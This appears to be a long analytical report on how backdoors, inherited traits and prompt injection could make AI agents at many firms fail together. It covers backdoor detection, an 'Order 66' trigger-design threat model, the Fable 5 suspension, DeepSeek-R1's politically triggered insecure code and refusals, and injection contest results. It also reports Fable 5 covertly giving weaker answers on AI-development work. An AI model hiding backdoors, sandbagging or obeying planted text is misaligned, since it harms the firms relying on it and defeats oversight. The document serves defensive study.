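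The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none.

Developers often train new or cheaper models partly on text from existing ones. If that text can carry traits that filters can't detect, versions in the same family may have more in common than their names and release dates suggest. If the planted behaviour passed from the affected version, used by 10% of firms, to sibling versions used by another 30%, the number of exposed firms in the worked example of the five shares would rise from 300 to 1,200. Firms that use a second developer's model would gain real protection against this route,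 because transfer between families is weak. The size of the effect in commercial families is unknown, because the experiments used mostly small models and harmless traits, and developers publish little about how they train new versions.

### How well backdoor detection works

A developer can examine a model's weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares the changes with those in clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model tested. At first it also flagged two of the six clean models, both of which the researchers had trained more slowly than the others. After a correction, it flagged none. With only six clean models tested, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). The method also needs trustworthy clean models for comparison.

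Other methods look for the trigger in what a model writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner lets a model generate text freely, in the hope that it will reproduce poisoned training data it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

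Customers with only API access to a model can still feed its answers back to it and watch for strange behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports finding triggers in 2.16% of these feedback rounds across six models, with false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, 100 of them would give an 89% chance of finding a backdoor and a 16% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model.

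Finally, a provider can watch for inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour while the model runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that scores how unusual an input's effect on the model is. On a model with 8 billion parameters and a simple trigger, the method scored a triggered input as more unusual than a normal one about 99% of the time. But a provider handles millions of requests, so even a small proportion of false alarms would be more than its staff could check.

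*SpecGuard* (2026) detects triggered backdoors using a small model that predicts the large model's next words, a common way to speed up answers. The small model predicts triggered behaviour poorly, so the large model accepts fewer of its predictions. The method missed only 0.0 to 0.3% of triggered queries, and most false alarms came from short answers. It can fail if the small model has learned the same backdoor. This is a serious weakness when both models come from one developer, because they may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages, or one may have been trained on the other's text.

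All these experiments tested backdoors that researchers had made themselves, and an attacker would try to avoid the published methods.

### What a simultaneous attack would need

Matsuoka calls a mass activation the "Order 66" scenario, after the *Star Wars* command that turned a whole army against its leaders. In this analysis, several conditions must all hold: the hidden rule exists, survives and meets its trigger, the agent has authority over something valuable, and recovery fails. The planted rule and its trigger must also reach enough deployments. (Agents could also spread a harmful rule to one another while running, which is a separate route.)

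Attackers who want to hit thousands of firms would have trouble choosing a trigger. A rare phrase would have to appear in material that agents at many firms read at about the same time, and this kind of trigger was the weak one in Hu and colleagues' tests. Their strong trigger needed no delivery, but it picked out a particular company's machines, so it is better suited to spying than to a mass attack. An ordinary string common enough to appear at thousands of firms would probably also appear in the provider's tests and expose the backdoor before release. A future date avoids the problems of delivery and early exposure, because it arrives everywhere at once and not before. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can react to a year. Providers can test for such a trigger by giving the model false future dates, although they would have to guess which tasks to test.

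The behaviour must then survive until the trigger appears. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model on them and release it, and can't choose which version that will be. When customers move to a newer version, the attacker needs the poison to have got into that one too.

Permissions further reduce the number of firms at risk. Matsuoka compares four kinds of deployment. A model that only chats can do no more than write misleading text, and an agent in an isolated workspace can destroy only that workspace. The dangerous agents are those with broad tools, shared credentials and no separate backups. Because the attack needs every condition to hold, a check outside the model that blocks dangerous actions can stop it even if nobody finds the backdoor.

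The number of firms hit could vary widely, as in this example with invented numbers. In the earlier example, 3,000 firms gave agents privileged access and ran the affected version. Suppose the trigger reaches 30% of them, the agent can run the command at half of those, it does so 10% of the time, and nothing outside the model stops it in 20% of those cases. Then 3,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 9 firms are hit. If the trigger instead reaches 90% of the firms and the agent runs the command 90% of the time when it can, 243 firms are hit.

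Early activations could also expose the attack. If those 3,000 firms each run 200 sessions a day, they run 600,000 in total. A backdoor that misfired in 0.1% of them, as some did in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, would do so 600 times a day. Even a rate of one in a million would mean about four misfires a week. A strange command in a log may go unnoticed, but a single alert led to the discovery of the SolarWinds operation. The SolarWinds attackers could switch off their backdoor at firms that didn't interest them, whereas a behaviour in the weights stays active for every customer. If that behaviour relies on a program from one server, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, defenders who find the server's address can block it everywhere.

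### Planted and unplanned behaviour

A disposition that nobody planted avoids most of these obstacles, because it needs no attacker, poisoned text or secret phrase. Training may even strengthen it. If getting around barriers helps an agent finish its tasks, reinforcement learning rewards the habit, whereas a backdoor earns no reward and lasts only because later training rarely affects it. The circumstances that bring out a disposition, such as a failed permission check, are common at firms that use agents. They can also be odd enough to look like a planted trigger. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, though there is no evidence that anyone planned this.

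Nobody chooses when an unplanned disposition takes effect, so the first incidents could warn other firms unless the same circumstances arise everywhere at once. Testers are also more likely to find such a disposition than a backdoor, because they can recreate a failed permission check without knowing a secret trigger. An unplanned disposition is more likely than a backdoor to harm many firms, but a working backdoor would be more likely to do so on a single day. Limiting what an agent may do reduces both risks, whereas searching for backdoors does not address unplanned dispositions.

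## Served and open-weight models: Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-R1 compared

The response to a dangerous behaviour in a model depends largely on who holds copies of the weights. The developer of a served model and its cloud partners hold all the authorized copies and can switch them off, but the developer of an open-weight model can't reach copies that other people have downloaded. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for every customer within hours of a government order. Nobody could have disabled every copy of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model in which CrowdStrike reported a strange weakness in 2025.

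### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

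On June 12, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., requests to either model returned an error, according to aicentral's *Grounded*.

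The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* repeats press reports that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

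Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing special, because every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's process also had few checks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. One department was therefore able to withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, on evidence whose importance was disputed.

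### What stopped and what kept running

The shutdown also affected people who used Fable 5 through other companies' products. GitHub (2026) suspended it the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but Copilot's other Claude models kept working. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) pointed out that the immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Copilot's business customers could use it only if an administrator had switched it on.

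Many customers went back to Opus 4.8. A research group at Ashoka University in India had planned to test Fable 5 on medical questions but dropped the model, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*. Cosmic, a software vendor, told its customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that agents which had switched automatically to Opus 4.8 would stay there until someone switched them back.

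The suspension withdrew a model but no credentials. If a firm's agent with privileged access loses Fable 5 and continues with Opus 4.8, it keeps its key and the same powers. That is fine if the problem was confined to Fable 5, but switching helps much less if the two models share the flaw, which is possible when one developer trains both.

Falling back also leaves more firms using the same model. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 20 use Fable 5 and 50 use Opus 4.8. If all 20 fall back to Opus 4.8, a flaw in it can affect 70 firms instead of 50, while staff are busy with the outage.

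Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It suggested ranking the affected processes by importance, autonomy and reversibility, then deciding which can use another model and which should stop. For an agent that can change accounts or production systems, stopping is probably the better default until someone has tested the replacement model. People would have to do the work in the meantime, which may be difficult for a firm that has reorganized around its agents.

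### How Fable 5 came back

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a list of approved organizations, while Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms, after about 18 days without it. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards.

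In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users soon complained that the model had got worse, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Because filters count as part of a version, customers in July were using a new version of Fable 5 under the old name, and pinning could not have prevented this. The classifier also made the behaviour harder to reach without removing it from the weights.

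Anthropic had already shown during launch week that a provider can build less visible restrictions into a served model. It disclosed in Fable 5's long technical documentation that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to requests it classified as work on building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Developers knew what to look for only because Anthropic had documented it. After they protested, Anthropic apologized and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 was answering instead, as aicentral describes.

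### How much served copies of one model differ

Even under central control, a provider's customers may run different models. *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026) reported Ramp's August finding that Fable 5 brought in 11% of Anthropic's business revenue, far less than Opus 4.8. Because Fable 5 costs more, its share of use was presumably even smaller. A flaw found only in Fable 5 would therefore not have affected most of the work that businesses give to Claude.

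Different companies may also operate copies of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the successor on sale in November 2026, lists two fast services on Google's cloud, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. A bug in one operator's serving code might not affect the other's customers, but a flaw in the weights or an order to shut the model down would affect both operators' customers.

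The third source of variety is the safeguards. Anthropic continued the pairing of Fable and Mythos with versions 5.1 and 5.2, and security teams and life scientists can apply for looser restrictions on some models. This variety matters a good deal for misuse by customers, because a request for help with an attack may succeed in one tier and fail in the other. It probably matters much less for a disposition in the weights, because the classifiers detect requests on dangerous subjects, and a human-resources agent can give an employee too much access without any such request. Anthropic reasoned similarly. It tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same.

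The safeguards also mean that a firm that upgrades to Fable 5.2 may still receive some answers from a much older model, with that model's flaws. In most Claude applications, Fable 5.2 still passed flagged security requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic was by then selling Opus 5.5. When Fable 5 launched, fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a handover, but an agent that administers security systems would probably trigger one more often.

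A provider can spot patterns across customers only if it keeps the data. Anthropic required 30-day storage of requests and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even when customers used them through another company, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. GitHub said the other Claude models in Copilot remained under an agreement to store nothing. Anthropic therefore kept records of Copilot use only for a new model that few customers had adopted, not for the older ones that most presumably used. Anthropic has since announced a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. How well it reveals patterns across firms will depend on what it sends back to Anthropic.

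### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025. The full model has 671 billion parameters. In November, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike, the company behind the faulty update of 2024, tested the downloaded weights so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the result.

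The researchers prepared 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. Before each task they told the model that it was a coding assistant, and in most cases they added whom the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the task. With 121 variants of the instruction and five attempts at each task, they collected 30,250 answers from each model they tested. Another language model judged whether the code was secure. A person checked 85 of its verdicts and found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

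R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instruction had no added words, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Each variant produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, where the normal rate would give about 48. If the normal rate also comes from 250 independent answers, chance would produce an increase this large in about one comparison in 70. CrowdStrike had 120 variants to compare with the plain instruction, so one or two such increases would be unsurprising even if the added words had no effect. The pattern across variants is better evidence, because the code was significantly less secure when the added words mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

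A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked R1 for a complete web application and included several of these terms in the request. R1 produced a working application, but anybody could open the administrator's panel. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities each time. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

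Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. This association could then have affected its code without anyone at DeepSeek intending it. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. The test used no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

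CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI coding tools. Its figures also depend on an automated judge that is wrong about one time in eleven. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, brought the finding to a wider audience on the policy site Lawfare, but as commentary, without a new test. An independent replication by a group with no commercial interest in the result would be far more valuable.

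Even if the figures are right, R1 is a weak example of many firms failing together. Every copy has the trait, but it appears only at firms whose instructions contain the sensitive terms. Most firms never use those terms, so the fourth of the five shares is small. The damage is also slow, because insecure code does no harm until an attacker finds it. The trait is more useful as an example of a flaw that became public when many users already had copies of the model.

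### Which descendants inherit the flaw

Every unmodified copy of R1 has the trait, whichever company hosts it. Copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware probably have it too, because compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour.

Fine-tuned copies are less predictable. Backdoor experiments suggest that further training removes a hidden behaviour mainly when the training examples cover the same subject. If ordinary flaws work similarly, a copy of R1 fine-tuned to summarize medical records would probably still write worse code for a customer in Tibet, since its new training doesn't cover coding. A copy fine-tuned on many examples of secure code might improve, but its makers would have to test it with sensitive terms such as "Tibet" to find out.

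CrowdStrike did test one distilled version, a smaller model built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and trained on R1's answers. The trait appeared there too and was often stronger. This doesn't conflict with the finding that subliminal learning works best between models with a shared base, because R1's answers could have included open refusals and hostile remarks about certain groups, which a model with any base can learn from. Comparing the distilled model with the same Llama model before distillation would show how much of the trait came from R1.

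Developers quickly build new models from popular open-weight ones. About a week after R1's release, the head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, counted more than 500 models derived from R1, with five times as many downloads as the original. In April 2025 Alibaba said that more than 100,000 models had been derived from its Qwen family. These counts don't show how many firms have inherited a particular flaw, because many of the models are probably experiments that no business uses, and the counts leave out models that companies build and keep private.

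Served models can have descendants too. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and Fable 5's classifiers check for this. Such training could pass a trait to another company's model, which Anthropic could not withdraw.

### Control and recall compared

| | Served model, such as Fable 5 | Open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
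| Who can change its behaviour | The provider, or an intruder in its systems; a cloud partner, through the serving code | Whoever holds a copy, for that copy only |
| How fast a change spreads | Within hours, to every customer of the version | At whatever pace each holder replaces its copy |
| How many versions coexist | A limited number that the provider chooses, with different safeguards | Possibly thousands, with no complete list |
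| Who can observe misuse across customers | The provider, if it stores the data or receives reports | Nobody for all copies; each host for its own customers |
| Who can recall the model | The provider, or a government that can give it orders | Nobody, though a host can stop offering it |
| How long a known flaw survives | Until the provider retrains or retires the model; a filter may hide it sooner | As long as anyone runs an uncorrected copy |

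The distinction between served and open-weight models is less strict in practice, because many firms rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. For those customers, the host has much the same control as Anthropic has over Fable 5, including the power to switch the model off. But one host's decision does not affect other hosts or anyone with a private copy.

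An order can do little about open weights. Anthropic's list of models that could reproduce Amazon's finding included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If the behaviour was dangerous enough to justify suspending Fable 5, it was also dangerous in Kimi, but a letter from Lutnick could not have removed the copies that people had already downloaded. Safeguards can't take the place of a recall either. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) explains that anyone who runs an open model can leave out the classifiers, and that researchers have shown an attacker with the weights can always find a way past any restraint the developer trained in.

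The case for open weights is that no one can change every copy from a single place. An intruder at DeepSeek today could tamper with future downloads and with DeepSeek's own service, but not with a copy of R1 that a firm downloaded in 2025 and runs on its own machines. That firm would also have been safe from a suspension like Fable 5's. Kahn reports that more American companies began to discuss open models after the shutdown, although the most capable ones are Chinese and carry political risks of their own.

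Moving from Claude to open-weight models produces variety only if firms choose different models or modify the ones they download. If thousands of companies switch to the same model and run it unmodified, they have as much in common as before, and nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to have a flaw.

### How much a recall is worth

Suppose 3,000 firms run a flawed version of a model and somebody discovers the flaw after 10 days. If the model is served and the provider withdraws it at once, the total exposure is 3,000 × 10 = 30,000 firm-days. If it is open-weight, each firm has to replace it separately. Suppose half of the firms still using it do so every 30 days. The average firm then takes another 43 days, and the total is 3,000 × 53, or about 160,000 firm-days. For the open-weight total to match the served one, variety in the versions firms run would have to reduce the number of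 firms with the flaw from 3,000 to about 560.

The comparison changes when a flaw takes longer to find. About 300 days passed between R1's release and CrowdStrike's report. With that delay, exposure is 900,000 firm-days for the served model and about 1.03 million for the open-weight one. Variety would now only have to reduce the number of affected firms from 3,000 to about 2,600 to make the two equal. Recall is therefore most valuable for flaws that are found quickly, while even a little variety makes up for the lack of recall when a flaw is subtle and takes a long time to find.

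This calculation assumes that people find the flaw equally fast in both kinds of model, but they may find it faster in either one. A provider that can see many customers' requests is more likely to notice agents that misbehave openly. Outsiders are more likely to find a subtle trait when they can test the weights without the provider's filters, as CrowdStrike did. They can also read the model's full reasoning, whereas customers of a served model see only what the provider chooses to show.

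If a flaw does all its damage within a day, the served model loses its advantage, because recalling it the next morning would be too late.

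## Prompt injection contests: the same text working against many agents

Prompt injection lets an attacker exploit a weakness in a model by planting text that an agent will read, without tampering with the model's weights or stealing a token. Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run large public contests that measured how often this works and whether a text that works on one model also works on others.

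### Why an agent can take a web page for an instruction

Suppose a company's agent plans deliveries and checks a public website for national holidays. The scaffold fetches the page and adds it to the text the model already has, which includes the company's standing instructions and an employee's request. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to rank the company's instructions above anything in a web page, but this training only produces a tendency. A language model reads commands and data through the same channel, whereas ordinary software can keep them apart, so that a customer's name in a database never runs as a command.

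If somebody adds a note to the holiday page asking any agent that reads it to do something, the model may ignore the note or follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker chats with the agent himself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that an indirect attacker needs no access to the conversation between the agent and its user. He only has to place text in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will read.

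A model's tendency to follow certain kinds of planted text is in its weights, so agents running the same version share it at every firm. It is less clear whether one text can exploit that tendency at all of those firms, because their agents have different instructions, tools and tasks.

### The contest published in March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The agent used business or household tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with mouse and keyboard in 8. Participants wrote text for a fixed spot in something the agent was reading, such as an email, to try to make it take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened, because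 users tend to read only the final answer.

Excluding duplicates, participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded in 8,648, or 3.2%. They succeeded against every model. The success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. At least one attack worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a pilot), and against Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

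A real attack could succeed more or less often than these percentages suggest. The contest made attacks easier because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, and Gray Swan asked providers to switch off their outer filters. But the percentages also understate the risk from an attacker who prepares. A rate of 0.5% means that participants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5, whereas a real attacker can test texts beforehand and plant only one that has worked. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half of them worked again.

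### Transfer between models

To test whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others, Gray Swan selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. It ran them against all 13 models and two more, leaving out the screen-based scenarios for models that can't process images.

How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. (With only 44 attacks, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 15 points.) Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 25 to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. A text that beats the most resistant model will therefore probably work on many others, but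 success against a weak model is little evidence that a text will work on strong ones.

Averaged over the whole set, attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attacks on weaker models dominate the set. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks (1.6%) came from Opus 4.5, because participants so rarely succeeded against it. The averages therefore mostly measure how well a model resists attacks that worked on weaker models.

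The transfer rates also include attacks that had already succeeded against the same model. For Opus 4.5, 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of these must have been reruns of the 44 attacks that had already worked against it. Without those 44 attacks, its transfer rate is at most 1.7%.

The selection of attacks is also a problem, because participants chose their own targets and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Someone who had beaten one model could try the same text on the next, so the collection probably contains more transferable attacks than a random sample would. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy, because participants saw the models under random false names, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher failure rates.

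### How universal the universal attacks were

Gray Swan also searched the successful attacks for near-copies. Software turned each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, then linked texts whose lists were very similar. A cluster of linked texts counted as universal if its texts had worked in at least three scenarios. The largest held 63 submissions, all from one participant, which together had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. The other four clusters held 6 to 19 submissions each and covered 3 to 8 scenarios.

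The 63 submissions cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and 9 models, so they don't show that one text worked on all of them. The participant may have failed in the rest or never tried them. The clusters contain only successes, so we can't tell which. The submissions also differed by a sentence or a few words. An attacker who knows his target can make such changes, but someone who plants one note on a public page has to use the same wording for every agent that reads it.

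Even so, the largest cluster is the contest's best evidence that the weakness is general. One person found a template that needed little change from task to task and worked against models from several developers.

### What changed since the 2025 contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), published in July of that year, reports on an earlier Gray Swan contest.

| | Earlier contest (March–April 2025) | Later contest (published March 2026) |
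|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only, usually with concealment |
| Success rate, indirect attacks | 27.1% of sessions | 3.2% of attempts |
| Scenarios in which the best model failed | All | 13 of 37 |

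In 2025, indirect attacks, which plant text for the agent to read, made agents take forbidden actions in 36.8% of sessions, compared with 4.2% for direct attacks, which are made by chatting with the agent. The later contest therefore concentrated on indirect attacks.

The fall from 27.1% to 3.2% is not a reliable measure of improvement, because the two contests calculated success rates differently. The earlier one divided successes by user sessions, while the later one divided them by single attempts and usually required concealment as well. The last row of the table is better evidence of progress, since every model in 2025 was beaten in every scenario. That comparison is also imperfect, because participants made about 82,000 attempts per model in the first contest and 21,000 in the second, so Opus 4.5 faced fewer attacks.

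The earlier paper also reports how often one template worked on a single model across many scenarios. With only the requested action changed, the template succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Transfer between models was already high. The paper shows it only as a heatmap, but Zou, one of its authors, said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50% of attacks transferred. The paper concludes that there is a risk of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

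### Results for current models

Newer models resist the contest attacks much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July 2026, uses attacks from a contest held in the first quarter of the year. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the rate was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, so a firm that picks a cheaper model from a family may be considerably easier to attack.

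Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refined their texts on test scenarios. All the models in this table used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Contest attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding, share of attempts | Browser, share of attempts | Browser with outer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% | 0% |
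| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did well on the contest attacks and in coding, yet almost a third of the attempts in the browser succeeded. Sonnet 5 was the weakest of the four on contest attacks and the strongest in the browser. The attacks differed from test to test, so the setting may not explain all of this, but one model can clearly be hard to attack in one job and easy in another. (Other researchers have changed only the scaffold and measured the effect.)

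The outer safeguards in the last column check what comes in from web pages and block dangerous actions going out. With them on, no attack on Opus 5, Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% of scenarios (at 95% confidence), and Anthropic was testing its own product. Every customer who uses the safeguards has the same ones, so a text that got past them could work at many firms.

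The Decoder reported the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that OpenAI had conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Later tests support the more cautious view. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks against 19 models on long tasks and found that a substantial fraction succeeded, and that greater capability alone did not make models safer.

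Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in November 2026, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, that contest attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude versions. They then built an automated attacker on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, and allowed it up to 320 tries in each of 100 new scenarios. Argon resisted every attempt in 66% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 1%. After 150 tries, Argon had resisted the attacker built on itself in 87% of scenarios and attackers built on weaker models in about 97 to 100%. Its resistance may therefore decline as attackers get better models.

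The researchers switched off Google's outer defences and did not test Claude or GPT as targets. The attacker wrote a new text for each scenario and model. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can still compromise most of these models, but not that any single text works on many of them.

### Three kinds of transfer

The argument about shared models needs evidence that the same injected text works at many firms. The text could work in three ways, and the contests tested some of them much better than others.

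| Transfer between | What the data show | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments of one version | At least half of the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again in the same scenario, and lightly edited templates worked in many scenarios | One unedited text at real firms with different scaffolds, tools and filters |
| Versions in one family | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar weak points, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Apart from its own, only Sonnet 4.5's attacks beat Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time | Whether the same texts beat the current members of a family, such as Sol and Luna |
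| Models from different developers | Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 beat every other model 44 to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely beat strong ones | Texts that beat today's most resistant models, with the providers' filters switched on |

The first kind matters most for the risk from a shared model, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The contests tested one model in many scenarios, but Gray Swan designed all of them, and the attackers could see each scenario while writing their attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of one fixed text against the agents of many independent companies.

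The third kind complicates the five shares because the first share counts only firms that use one model family. If a text also works on other developers' models, that starting number is too low, and a firm can't rely on a second supplier for protection. Moving to a more resistant model still helps, since most of the texts in the collection failed against the most resistant ones. Researchers have separately studied whether models from different developers also make the same ordinary mistakes.

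The contests also didn't test whether an attacker could get the text to the agents. Gray Swan put each text directly into what the agent was reading, but an attacker who wants to reach thousands of firms needs a page or file that all those firms' agents open.

### One note and three firms

The holiday website is such a page. Suppose someone plants a harmless note there, asking any agent that reads it to put the word "marigold" at the top of its company's status page, where customers look for news of delays. Three firms run the same model version and send their agents to the website.

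The first firm's agent can only read web pages and draft delivery plans. If the model follows the note, the worst result is a stray word in a draft, which a planner deletes. The second firm's agent can propose changes to the status page, but an employee has to approve them. She sees "marigold" and rejects the change. The third firm's agent publishes its own updates, so customers see the word within seconds.

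Suppose there are 100 firms of each kind, and the model follows the note half the time, which is roughly how often contest attacks worked again on the same model. After every agent has read the page once, 150 have followed the note, but only 50 status pages have changed, all at firms of the third kind. If the agents read the page on five working days, with an independent 50% chance of following the note each time, 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of them will have followed it at least once, and about 97 status pages will have changed. No status pages will have changed at the other 200 firms, provided the employees who approve changes read them first.

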